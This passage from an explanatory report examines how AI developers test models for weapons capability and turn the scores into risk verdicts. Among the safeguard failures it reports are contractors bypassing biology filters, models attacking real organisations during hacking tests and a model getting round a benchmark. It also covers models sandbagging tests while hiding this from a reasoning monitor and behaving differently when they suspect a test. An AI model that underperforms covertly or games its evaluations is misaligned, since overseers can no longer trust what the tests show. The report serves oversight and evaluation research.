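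Both Mowshowitz and Anthropic worry more about what the gap implies for the company's other safeguards. Anthropic now thinks it more likely that there are similar failures it doesn't know about. In its previous risk report, published in February while the filters were still off, it hadn't considered the contractors' platforms as a source of risk. It has since raised its assessment of the February risk from very low to low.

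Anthropic learned of another failure on the same platforms from an outsider. A few contractors had obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview without being blocked by biology filters. According to The Next Web, Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the route had already been open for several weeks.

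### Attempts that nobody records

Companies can count only the attempts they notice. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to the state institutions of hostile countries, it found about 35 separate biological research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. A weapons scientist with a normal account in a permitted country wouldn't have appeared in that search. Neither would someone who ran an open-weight model on a private computer, since no company logs those conversations. The five published cases aren't a fair sample of the detected ones either, because Anthropic picked the most notable.

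A company may not be able to say how many incidents it has missed, even after looking for them. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its hacking tests and found three in which its models had attacked real organisations. Rep. Casar's office complained in a follow-up letter that the company still hadn't fully answered whether there were others.

Other companies' silence is even harder to interpret. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, praised Anthropic for catching and publishing the five cases, but pointed out that it did so voluntarily. A company that has published no such cases may have had none, found some and not disclosed them, or never looked.

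### What stronger evidence would look like

Suppose the yeast student's notebook records six weeks of dead cultures, during which the student searched the internet and asked a supervisor for help. Then a model suggests a cause that nobody had considered, the student changes that one thing, and the next three cultures live. This is good evidence of uplift even without a second student for comparison, because the notebook shows how the same student did with only the internet and a supervisor. The evidence would be stronger if an older model and a free one were asked the same question and neither found the cause.

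For a weapon, the equivalent would be a project that had stalled, a dated conversation in which a model solved the problem, and physical evidence that the solution worked. Investigators could search the laboratory for notebooks and samples and match them with the AI company's logs. Evidence of intent would have to come from outside the conversations, such as from orders, payments or witnesses. If the case went to court, the defence would have reason to look for mistakes that the company and the prosecutors had missed.

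One case like this would show that a model had given at least one person serious help, whatever its developer had said about it. It wouldn't show how often that happens, and a model might be able to help even if years passed without such a case. It would also mean somebody had already solved a real problem in making a weapon, so a company that waited for this evidence before strengthening its safeguards would be acting too late.

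## When does a low score show that a capability is missing?

A company can't wait for someone to try to build a weapon, so it has to judge a model by tests, and some of its most important decisions rest on tests that the model failed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra fell short of the company's thresholds on four tests of advanced biology, and OpenAI concluded that it didn't have to treat the model as Critical in that field.

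A failed test is weaker evidence about a model's capabilities than a passed one. Someone who stays out of a pool may be unable to swim, but may also just be cold. OpenAI accepts this about its own tests, writing that "evaluations represent a lower bound on potential capabilities", because further training, longer runs or different prompts could bring out more than its testers saw.

### Scores that are too high

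A success is good evidence of a capability only if the model didn't rely on a remembered answer. On ExploitBench, which asks models to build attacks from known software flaws, Astra scored 100% even at the lowest effort setting that OpenAI tried. OpenAI suspects that Astra had seen some of these flaws in its training data, which would have inflated the score. In one task, it failed to exploit the intended flaw, then remembered a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore made a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test, which shows that the ability was real.

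A model can also work out which test it is taking. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.6 guessed that it was facing BrowseComp, a benchmark of web research, and used the skill that the benchmark measures to bypass it.

A test's grader can give mistakes high scores. OpenAI is retiring a DNA design test in which a program predicts how well each design would work and no one checks the designs in a laboratory. OpenAI expects that as models improve, it will become harder to tell whether a higher score means a model is better at biology or is just imitating the program's errors.

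Another test that OpenAI is retiring could overstate or understate a model's ability. The model sees five candidate proteins and has to identify those that bind to a target. Exactly one always does, but the test is supposed to hide that from the model. A label that the testers had left in the software revealed it to some early versions of Astra. With that information, picking one protein at random would be right 20% of the time, not far below OpenAI's threshold of 30%. The released Astra scored 0%. If the score is simply the percentage of right answers, that is worse than picking one at random, so the zero may reflect how many proteins Astra named rather than its ability to tell which one binds.

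### Refusals, prompts, tools and users

Refusals are the easiest cause of a low score to spot. OpenAI has a private set of 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge. The most common answer among experts is right on 80% of them. Astra scored 63%, the equivalent of 38 questions. When OpenAI counted refusals and deliberately incomplete answers as correct, the score rose to 90%, or 54 questions. Harding and Sharadin favour leaving out the 16 questions that Astra refused or deliberately answered incompletely, which gives 38 out of 44, or 86%. Astra would reach the experts' 80% on the full set if it knew the answers to at least 10 of those 16.

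OpenAI uses the highest figure as a cautious upper limit. This is reasonable for deciding on safeguards but bad for tracking progress, because a model that refused all 60 questions would score 100%. OpenAI attributes large jumps in some of its scores mostly to safety training.

A better remedy is to test a version of the model meant not to refuse, as Anthropic did for its trials with people on Mythos 5.1. Even that version occasionally refused or did poorly on dangerous biology, and Anthropic suspects that its scientific judgement was somewhat worse than the released model's. So a careful evaluator tests both versions and reports the better result. On one of OpenAI's protein tests, the ordinary Astra scored 0.40 and the version without refusals scored 0.35, which suggests that refusals didn't limit the ordinary model's score.

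Weak prompts are harder to rule out as the cause of a low score. Evaluators can ask several people to write prompts independently, show the model worked examples, and let it check and revise its answers. Fort's small models did much better at finding software flaws once a program made them check and revise their answers. A weakness that survives all these changes is more likely to be real. Anthropic found that better prompts and software partly corrected Mythos 5.1's mistakes, but gaps in its knowledge and in its ability to produce new ideas remained "even with persistent effort". The model tended to arrive at the same design however users worded their requests.

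Evaluators can test whether missing tools explain a low score by varying the tools a model has. One of Anthropic's tests asks models to predict which altered shells of a harmless virus will assemble properly. Anthropic ran each model with five sets of resources. In one, the model had only its own reasoning. In another, it had a ready-made program for analysing proteins, and in the other three it had different public data from which to build such a program. If a model fails with all five, a lack of tools is probably not the only reason.

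Sometimes a model scores low because the test or its tools don't work properly. OpenAI had to correct Astra's scores on a health benchmark after finding that it had set up the test wrongly. In the exercises for Mythos 5.2, the teams met serious practical problems, and their reports scored poorly for feasibility. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic attributed some of these problems to its product and tools rather than the model's ability. Better software might therefore raise the scores, but it would be less likely to fix the other failing Anthropic described, a tendency to overestimate the novelty of small variations on existing work. Evaluators can distinguish the two kinds of failure by reading the records of failed runs, which takes time but doesn't require a new experiment.

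Unskilled users can make a score too low when a test is meant to measure what a model can do at its best. This is not a problem in a trial of how much a model helps novices, because their clumsy questions are part of what the researchers want to measure. When Anthropic had its own science fellows try to plan a catastrophic attack with Mythos 5.1, the fellows found they needed their expertise to phrase questions in a way that got useful answers. To reduce this error, evaluators can pair subject experts with experienced users of models, give them time to practise, and also run the model alone.

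### Three hours or a million tokens

Evaluators also have to decide how long a model may work. In September 2026, outside reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 system card argued that Anthropic may have set this limit too low on one test. Participants in the test receive RNA sequences with scores from an unnamed experiment, then predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that should score highly. Since 2018, 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology have taken it, and they were told to spend no more than two to three hours. Mythos 5.1 had a graphics processor, one million tokens and two hours of computer time for running its tools.

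The reviewers put the pay of a research scientist in this field at about $150 to $250 an hour, so the two to three hours of human work were worth $300 to $750. A million tokens from Fable 5.1, the public version of the same model, cost $50, which makes the human work 6 to 15 times as expensive. The reviewers' own estimate was lower, at 2 to 10 times the model's resources, which leaves some room for costs that the token price omits, such as the graphics processor.

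The size of the gap depends on the unit. The two sides had about the same amount of time, but a million tokens is roughly 750,000 English words, far more than anyone could write in three hours. The $50 is Anthropic's price for text the model writes. Text it reads cost $10 per million tokens, so the real bill was probably smaller and the gap in money larger. By November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the next model cost $40 per million tokens written. By the reviewers' method, that price cut alone would raise the ratio to between 7.5 and 19, even though the task would be no harder.

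So the comparison of costs is a reason to suspect that the model's token budget was too small, but it can't show that a larger one would have helped. To find out, testers need to measure how the score changes with the budget. They could run the same task with a quarter of a million tokens, then half a million, one, two and four million, making several attempts at each level. If the average score hardly rose after one million, the reviewers' worry would mostly disappear. If it were still rising at four million, the published score would be a lower bound, and nobody could tell from it how well the model does with a larger budget.

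Curves like this can differ greatly between models. Digital Applied (2026) gives figures from Anthropic's June system card for a hard coding benchmark, on which testers can set how much a model reasons before it answers. Fable 5 scored about 11.5% at the lowest setting and 30.9% at the highest, so a tester who used only the lowest setting would have seen little more than a third of its best score. GPT-5.5 stayed near 5% or 6% at every setting, although better tools or further training might still raise its score. Testers also need to check that a model with a flat curve used its larger reasoning budget and didn't stop early.

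Anthropic reran the RNA task with a larger budget of two million tokens and 24 hours. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure, so the original test had understated its ability. But Anthropic had also given it eight graded reports from an older model's attempts, and nobody can tell how much the reports and the larger budget each contributed to the improvement.

Mythos 5.1's score on this task wasn't low. Its average beat at least three quarters of the people on both parts, and one of its eight attempts beat the best person at prediction. A larger budget could change the result on Anthropic's higher benchmark, which is an average above the best person.

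The number of attempts also limits what a low score can show. A model that succeeds on 31% of attempts will still fail eight in a row about 5% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that a model succeeds less than 1% of the time takes about 300 attempts, all of them failures. That many attempts are easy to run for hacking tasks, but impractical when a biologist has to mark every answer.

### Doing badly on purpose

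All these remedies assume that the model is trying to do well. A model that deliberately underperforms on a test is sandbagging, and OpenAI checked whether Astra could do this undetected. It told Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to do badly on WMDP, the public exam on weapons-related knowledge, and both lowered their scores from 84.8% to 68.9%, which doesn't look suspicious by itself. OpenAI then told them to hide this from a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. The monitor caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate mistakes, but fewer than 11% of Astra's.

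OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly. The experiment shows that Astra can hide its ability when instructed to, but it doesn't show that Astra would choose to. Still, testers could previously treat innocent-looking reasoning as decent evidence of honest effort, and with Astra it is much weaker evidence.

Astra's reasoning is also harder to use because it is shorter than Sol's and more often leaves out what a monitor would need. The UK's AI Security Institute could generally understand it, but found it compressed, with more unclear phrases. Astra also relies less on written reasoning. The institute estimated that, without any, Astra can solve about half of the maths problems that take a person 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for Sol. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide long reasoning inside unrelated text, so long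 and difficult tasks should still leave a readable trace.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people can detect sandbagging when they have more evidence than a model's reasoning. One team prepared five models, of which three were honest and two did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. A second team had 160 hours of work to find the sandbaggers, and could look inside the models but not train them. It judged one of the five correctly, accusing all three honest models and missing one of the sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, it judged two correctly, slightly fewer than the average of 2.5 expected from tossing a coin for each model.

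But the evaluators could learn what the sandbaggers were capable of without identifying them. Training a model on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every sandbagger. The same training sometimes improved the honest models too, so it was a poor way to identify sandbaggers. This hardly matters for judging danger, because a user with one example could also bring out the ability.

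This remedy worked only when the training used the same kind of question as the test, not examples from other tasks. Taylor and colleagues warn that their artificial sandbaggers, all made from one older open-weight model, may have been easier to correct than a model that sandbags for reasons of its own. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) reports that models were successfully trained to resist reinforcement learning, a common way of improving performance through trial and error. The remedy also requires correct answers, which are easy to supply for an exam with a key, but nobody has or should write a key for a new kind of weapon.

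### Models that recognise a test

To sandbag only in tests, a model must be able to tell a test from real use, and models often suspect they are being tested. Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, found that Astra expressed this suspicion in 41% of samples at a high effort setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about how Astra behaves otherwise. The true rates of suspicion may be higher, since a model can suspect a test without writing that down. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this among its limitations.

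Suspecting a test doesn't always change what a model does. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control simulated robots and found that suspicion had no systematic influence on their behaviour. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others, but this may be because a blatantly dangerous request both looks more like a test and is easier to refuse. In one episode the model wrote that the right answer might be to refuse, decided that the test probably required it to do the job, and did it.

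Most of this research is about how models choose to behave, and recognising a test of ability might have the opposite effect. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) separates models that think they are being tested on skill from those that think they are being tested on willingness to refuse, and finds that the first belief predicts compliance. A model that recognises a skill test may therefore try harder. Evaluators can make tests resemble real work and compare runs in which the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested with runs in which it didn't. *The Evaluation Differential* proposes that they then limit their claims to the conditions they tested, rather than report a general capability score.

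### When "it can't" is a fair conclusion

Evaluators can reasonably conclude from a low score that a capability is missing if their search would probably have found it. They don't have to try every prompt, since most claims that something is absent rest on an incomplete search. A good enough search means testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse, with working tools and skilled users, and training it on correct examples where safe ones exist. One way to check the search is to hide a known ability in a similar model, as Taylor and colleagues did, and see whether the evaluators can bring it out.

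The score should also have stopped rising. A plateau over several doublings of the budget is much better evidence than one low score, especially if new prompts and tools don't raise it either.

There also has to be a safety margin, because users will find better methods after the test. Its size should depend on how fast scores are improving and how far they are from the threshold. In one of OpenAI's protein tests, the score rose from 0.30 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.40 for Astra, so two more increases of that size would reach the provisional threshold of 0.60. In another, scores were closer to the threshold of 0.600 but barely changed, from 0.529 for Sol to 0.528 for Astra. An open-weight model needs a wider margin, since anyone can train it further and its developer can't take it back.

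Finally, the claim needs a date and the name of the exact version. Mythos Preview failed on the UK institute's simulated industrial network, for example, but a newer checkpoint succeeded within weeks. A developer could defend a statement like "this version, with these tools and up to four million tokens, failed all 300 attempts in September, and its partial scores stopped improving at one million tokens". The broader claim "our model can't do this" also covers every later prompt, tool and user, which no test in September could have included.

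## How do developers turn test results into a verdict?

In May 2025, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger protections than any of its earlier models had. Anthropic had not shown that Opus 4 would help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons, but it added the protections because it could not rule this out. The protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), include classifiers that block dangerous answers, rewards for people who find ways past the classifiers, and security against theft of the model's parameters. Claude Sonnet 4, released on the same day, kept the lighter ASL-2 protections, mainly training against harmful answers and a channel for reporting weaknesses.

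In Anthropic's trials of written planning, Opus 4 helped people by a ratio of 2.53 and Sonnet 4 by 1.70. These ratios don't show how much help is dangerous, so Anthropic had to decide that and how sure it needed to be. Other companies have since made different choices with similar evidence.

### "Not ruled out" and "shown"

An airline grounds a plane if its mechanics can't rule out a crack in the wing, but a court wouldn't convict the mechanics of negligence on the same evidence. The two may agree on how likely the crack is and still set different standards of proof, because their mistakes have different consequences.

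AI companies can differ in the same way. Suppose two companies each conclude from the evidence that there is a 40% chance their model has some dangerous capability. The company that strengthens its safeguards unless the chance is below 5% will strengthen them, while the one that waits until the chance is above 95% won't. Readers may conclude that only the first company has a dangerous model, though both made the same estimate.

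A company may also say it "cannot rule out" a capability because its tests have become too easy. If its only test is an exam that every recent model passes, it can't rule out the capability in any of them, including the harmless ones. The statement can therefore become true without anyone learning anything new about weapons.

### From Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2

Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has put less weight on ruling capabilities in or out and more on an overall judgement of risk, according to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card. Anthropic's February report on Claude Opus 4.6 gives some idea of how this works. Opus 4.6 scored 0.603 on questions about engineering harmless biological agents, while people with doctorates scored 0.14. It also passed the upper threshold on three of six computing tasks involving pathogens.

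The model looked less capable in the tests that involved people. Protocols in the written virology trial still averaged several critical failures. Experts who spent two days discussing weapons ideas with the model found it fast and broadly knowledgeable, but also overconfident, prone to inventing citations and poor at telling good ideas from implausible ones. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 did not reach CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, and rated the risk as low, "but with substantial uncertainty".

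Anthropic gave the trials more weight than the exams. That seems right, because the trials are closer to the work the threshold describes, and Anthropic considered the engineering questions a weak signal with no clear relation to the threshold. But if scoring four times as high as the experts doesn't count towards the threshold, it is unclear what score would.

The later verdicts also depended mostly on people's work with the models:

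| Model (2026) | Known weapons (CB-1) | Novel weapons (CB-2) | Main evidence on CB-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | Likely crossed | Not crossed | No plan by trained biologists both relied heavily on the model and was likely to succeed |
| Mythos 5 (June) | Treated as crossed | Not crossed, but "a much less clear judgment" | Critical gaps in all five teams' plans, although generalists did as well as specialists in a harmless exercise |
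| Mythos 5.1 (September) | Crossed | Not crossed, held "with some uncertainty" | Weak strategic judgement and few new ideas; specialists kept a small advantage |
| Mythos 5.2 (November) | As before | Not crossed | No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility; the model overestimated how new its ideas were |

The wording on CB-1 became firmer with each model up to Mythos 5.1. *CB Threat Models*, another page of the online summary, lists the threshold as "likely crossed" for Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic wrote that it would "treat" Mythos 5 as having the capability, and in September it judged that Mythos 5.1 has it. Mythos 5.1 scored no higher than its predecessor on the main virology exam. Anthropic had other evidence too, but someone who saw only the labels might think that the model's knowledge of virology had improved a lot between June and September.

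Anthropic has never said what result would have changed its answer on CB-2. It came closest with the virology trial, where its criterion in February was that an average of 1.8 or more critical failures would rule the capability out. By April, the criterion was only that an average below 1.8 would be notable.

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2, but he calls such verdicts "a function of vibes" and asks what higher number would have crossed the threshold. The outside reviewers who questioned Mythos 5.1's token budget also agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, though they warned in *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* that it may rest on the opinions of fewer than ten experts. They knew of no new automated test for CB-2 since 28 May. If models keep appearing every two months, so few experts may not have time to assess each one properly.

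### "Significantly help" and "functionally substitute"

The definition of CB-2 also changed during this sequence. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which had taken effect five days earlier, and Mythos 5 under version 3.3, which reworded the threshold.

In February, Anthropic defined the threshold as "the ability to significantly help threat actors" make and use weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. The new text, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, describes AI systems that "can functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main barrier to developing new weapons.

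Helping an expert is different from replacing one. Software that cuts an accountant's work from a week to a day helps significantly, but a firm without an accountant may still have to hire one.

Under the old wording, Anthropic's June warning that Mythos 5 could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers would have been hard to reconcile with a finding that the model did not meet the CB-2 threshold. Both might still have been true, because a team can get significant help with part of a project and be unable to finish it, and the old threshold applied only to weapons of extraordinary destructiveness. But the change in wording could plausibly have moved the model from above the threshold on 25 May to below it on 26 May, with the same trial results.

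Anthropic says the new wording better tracks the threat it has in mind, and this reason has some merit. In February the company had admitted that the threat was "inherently difficult to connect to AI capability evaluations", and "significantly help" doesn't specify what to measure. "Substitute" suggests an experiment in which teams without a rare specialist use the model and try to match teams that have one. Anthropic's crop exercises were rough versions of this.

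The new wording also leaves out other paths to harm. Mowshowitz considers a model replacing scarce experts a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that path. For example, a model might make a team's existing expert ten times as productive, or find a simpler route to a weapon that no longer needs the expert. Mowshowitz also expects companies to move their lines when a model technically crosses one in a way that seems harmless. Anthropic could have answered this suspicion by publishing its verdict on Mythos 5 under both the old and new definitions.

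The safeguards changed more than the label did. In February, Anthropic had not extended its classifiers to all the work that might lead to novel weapons, because blocking it could hold back useful biology. In June it launched Fable 5 with classifiers that blocked biology very broadly, although it had concluded that the model did not meet the CB-2 threshold. gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 gap shows biorisk* points out that Anthropic added protections for both thresholds even though it thought the model had met only one. As with Opus 4, doubt was enough for Anthropic to strengthen its safeguards.

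The article argues that gaps in measurement create a bias towards "not crossed" and intermediate warning levels would correct it. A level called "possibly crossed" would have described Anthropic's position on Mythos 5 better than a "no" with a long qualification. Developers would still need a rule for when a model enters that level.

### Compared with 2021 or with last month

OpenAI first treated a model as High capability in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent. Like Anthropic two months earlier, it called this a precaution and said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI measures such help against a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021.

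Meta compares a new model with models that are already available, so its baseline changes over time. In its May 2026 report on Code World Model, the small coding model, Meta found that the model generally performed at or below the level of three open-weight models in biology, chemistry and hacking. Meta concluded that releasing it was unlikely to add to the existing risk and rated the model "moderate". Part of the evidence was the comparison with Meta's own Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had released without publishing its scores in those three areas.

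Meta also didn't test whether someone could make Code World Model more dangerous with further training. It assumed that a malicious user wouldn't be an expert in developing language models. That may be true of most such users, but with an open-weight model, one person can do the training and put the result online for the others.

Reflection AI used a similar rule in November for Beam, its 501-billion-parameter open-weight model. Beam narrowly led on the pathogen exam but ranked eighth of 13 on both molecular biology and advanced research problems. On a test of whether an AI agent can get past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, it ranked eleventh by average score and fifth by best of three attempts. The best-of-three ranking may matter more, since an attacker can also try three times. Reflection AI judged Beam's contribution to the risk immaterial and so gave it the Limited rating.

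### The Beam trial

Reflection AI also ran a trial in which an outside provider recruited 20 participants from non-scientific backgrounds, none educated beyond undergraduate level. Ten used a pre-launch version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, with aliases hiding which was which. Participants had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus in a laboratory, using only the model they had been given, and did no laboratory work themselves.

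The consulting firm Nemesys Insights wrote the marking scheme with two outside influenza experts. The scheme had 14 pass-or-fail items, weighted by importance, which made up 80% of a plan's score. The other 20% depended on how far the plan got through the stages in the right order. One expert marked the plans.

The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4. But eight of the ten people with Kimi K3 and nine of the ten with Beam scored zero, and one person with Kimi K3 scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi K3 average would have been about 1.1. Reflection AI called the difference slight evidence that Beam is safer, but noted that it wasn't statistically significant. It concluded that neither model offers novices "material bio uplift".

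The trial had no group without a model, so it couldn't measure uplift over using the internet alone. This matters less than usual because scores can't go below zero. If the ten people with Beam averaged 0.4 points, Beam can't have raised their average by more than 0.4.

A test of ten people shows little about everyone else. Even if 39% of such novices could score some points with Beam, a group of ten would include at most one of them about 5% of the time. The score of 56 is harder to explain, because that person used Kimi K3, which was supposed to be the safe standard of comparison. In a study of weapons, the rare person who succeeds is the one to worry about, even if an outlier makes the average harder to estimate. That person may have known more biology than the others or been better at using Kimi K3. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the 56 came from the model.

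Refusals may explain part of the difference between the models. In a separate test by SecureBio, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused no more than 35.9%. Since users can train refusals away, the more important comparison is between versions of Beam and Kimi K3 that don't refuse.

The participants were also less qualified than the people described in Anthropic's CB-1 and OpenAI's High threshold, who have at least basic technical training. Under either policy, nine zeros from people without a scientific background would do little to settle whether Beam met the threshold. Beam also scored well above the experts on all four exams, which might have led to a precautionary label under either policy.

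### When every developer uses the last release

Reflection AI's comparison is useful for judging whether withholding Beam would protect people. If Kimi K3 is already free to download and helps people at least as much as Beam does, withholding Beam would protect almost nobody. But once Beam is released, the next developer can compare its own model with Beam.

Small trials make this worse, because even a large improvement may not be statistically significant. Suppose nobody in a group of ten succeeds with model A, and four of ten succeed with model B. By Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small groups, the difference isn't significant (P = 0.087), so B's developer rates its risk as Limited. Nine of ten people then succeed with the next release, model C. Compared with B's four, that isn't significant either (P = 0.057), so C's developer also rates it Limited. The success rate has risen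 from zero to 90% in two releases, but neither developer has found a material increase.

A larger trial would catch jumps like these but might still miss a series of small steps. Anthropic avoids this problem in principle by asking two questions in its risk reports: how much risk its models add to the risk from other developers' models, and how much risk there would be if every developer had models and practices like its own. If C's developer asked the second question, it couldn't use B as an excuse. In February, Anthropic answered "low" to both questions for novel weapons.

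### What the critics asked for in 2025

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch, a website that follows AI companies' safety practices, argued that the companies' test reports mostly didn't support their conclusions. The companies published strong biology results and then said the models weren't too dangerous, usually without explaining how the results supported this. Stein-Perlman also thought that weak elicitation made the models look less capable than they were. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, a separate project, STREAM, compared model reports with a standard for what they should disclose about chemical and biological tests, and found that none met it.

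Some later reports disclose much more. Anthropic's February report puts human scores beside the model's for several tests and identifies which results are hard to interpret. Reflection AI gives the number of questions, attempts and tokens for its biology exams, along with a paragraph on the limitations of each test. It also reports that Beam searched its test environment for files that looked like answers and found nothing useful. OpenAI published provisional thresholds for its tests of advanced biology, so readers can see how far GPT-6 Astra fell short of them.

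These changes make the scores easier to check, but the step from scores to verdict is still mostly unexplained. Reflection AI reports Beam's results to a tenth of a percentage point, yet gives no figure for how large a gain would have been "material".

### Writing the rule first

The threshold-exceedance framework, published in July 2026 by researchers at Amazon and Nemesys Insights, is an attempt to fix this. It requires testers to decide in advance who takes part, what they plan and what counts as material uplift. For biology, participants must have passed at least one relevant college course but not finished a degree in the subject. The imagined attacks must aim at 100 or more casualties. The baseline is public tools such as a search engine. Uplift counts as material only if it is both statistically significant and large enough to matter.

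Amazon's trial divided participants into three groups. The first planned without a model on the first day and revised its plans with a model on the second. The second group worked without a model throughout, and the third used one from the start. Comparing the plans from the first day shows how much the model helps people who start from nothing, which Gupta and colleagues call generative uplift. Comparing the first group's two versions is meant to show how much the model helps people improve an existing plan, which they call revisionist uplift. Experts who didn't know which group had written a plan graded each stage for accuracy, completeness and chance of success.

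The design lacks a group that revised its plans without a model. Most people improve a plan when they get a second day to work on it, so some of the apparent revisionist uplift could come from the extra time. A fourth group, revising with only a search engine, would separate the model's effect from that of the extra time.

The graders sometimes rated the instructions in plans written with the model as good as an expert's, across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. But the trial confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons. Given the same plans and grades, a company whose threshold was "gives expert-level instructions" might have labelled the model dangerous in all four fields, while one whose threshold was "material uplift" would have done so only in the radiological field.

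The framework still requires judgement. Someone has to justify setting the line at 100 casualties rather than 1,000, and one criterion requires success "across users with a given frequency", so each study must choose that frequency. The framework also covers only people with little training, so it couldn't be used to determine whether a model crosses CB-2. Its advantage is that testers make these choices before they know the results, when it is harder to set a line that their own model won't reach.

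Nemesys Insights also helped with the Beam trial, but that trial wouldn't have met the framework's criteria. Its participants came from non-scientific backgrounds, so many probably lacked the required biology course, and none of them worked with public tools alone. Reflection AI could fix the second problem by giving ten more people the same five hours but only a search engine.

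## Who can check a developer's claim?

Writing the rule first helps outsiders only if they can see whether the company followed it. A used-car buyer can read the advertisement, ask for the service records, test-drive the car or pay a mechanic to inspect the engine, and each check may catch a problem that the one before would miss. People who doubt a claim about an AI model have a similar range of checks, but they need the developer's permission for most of them.

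### Reading the report

Anyone can read a system card, though it may not contain enough to judge the claim. McCaslin is the lead author of a standard for what a card should contain. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies, then drew up a checklist for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. It has 28 criteria, some of them alternatives, in six groups:

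| Group | What the developer should disclose |
|---|---|
| Relevance | The threat that the test bears on, the scores that would show or rule out the capability, and a sample question with an answer |
| Construction and marking | The number and type of questions, how the writers checked them, and who or what marked the answers |
| Elicitation | The exact version of the model, the safeguards that were on, and how testers tried to get its best work |
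| Performance | Typical or best scores, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Baseline | Who the human experts were and how they scored, or another comparison and the reason for using it |
| Interpretation | The conclusion, the evidence for it, what would have shown it to be wrong, and any notable disagreements |

Some of these details could help an attacker. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that a company leave such details out of the public report and show them to an independent body, such as a government institute. The company would then include that body's statement in its report.

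Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out in spring 2025, before the standard existed, and were among the most detailed of their time. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, including 8 in full. No report met the other seven, even partly. The best-documented test in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23 criteria at least partly, and the best-documented test in the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

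None of the three companies published a sample question, fully described its elicitation, or said what result would have proved its conclusion wrong. More than a year later, Mowshowitz made the same complaint about Anthropic's conclusions on novel weapons.

Omissions like these can change what a reader concludes. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which showed readers that it had improved but not how capable it was. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison on the virology exam VCT favors the model, though, because the experts took a harder version.

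The STREAM checklist rates a company's reporting and not its tests, so a company could get full marks by describing a poor test very well. It also doesn't cover uplift trials or planning exercises with experts, which Anthropic's verdicts on novel weapons now mostly depend on. Ho and Berg found in 2025 that benchmarks were the only biological tests whose results outsiders could clearly interpret, because sample questions were usually available. But benchmarks are also the evidence furthest removed from actually making a weapon.

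Even a careful reader can't tell what a company has left out of its report. If a company ran twenty tests and published only the ten on which its model did worst, every figure in the report could still be correct.

### Seeing the unpublished evidence

A reviewer with access to all twenty results would notice the problem. The evaluation group METR has reviewed two of Anthropic's arguments about Claude Opus 4.6 with access to unpublished material. Neither argument was about weapons, but the reviews show what such access can reveal.

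The first argument was that the model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe through sabotage. METR (2026) agreed in March, after reading an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report. But METR thought Anthropic's tests might have missed bad behaviour because the model could tell it was being tested, and it pointed to some minor misbehaviour the tests had missed. METR also said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

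The second argument was that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic based this partly on an internal survey about the use of its models. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much about the overall risk. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR "would likely disagree" with Anthropic's conclusion if it had only Anthropic's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests supported it and nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any key field.

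METR agreed with Anthropic both times, but in May it also found that Anthropic had reached a correct conclusion from inadequate evidence. That finding was more useful than the agreement, because the same method might give the wrong answer for the next model.

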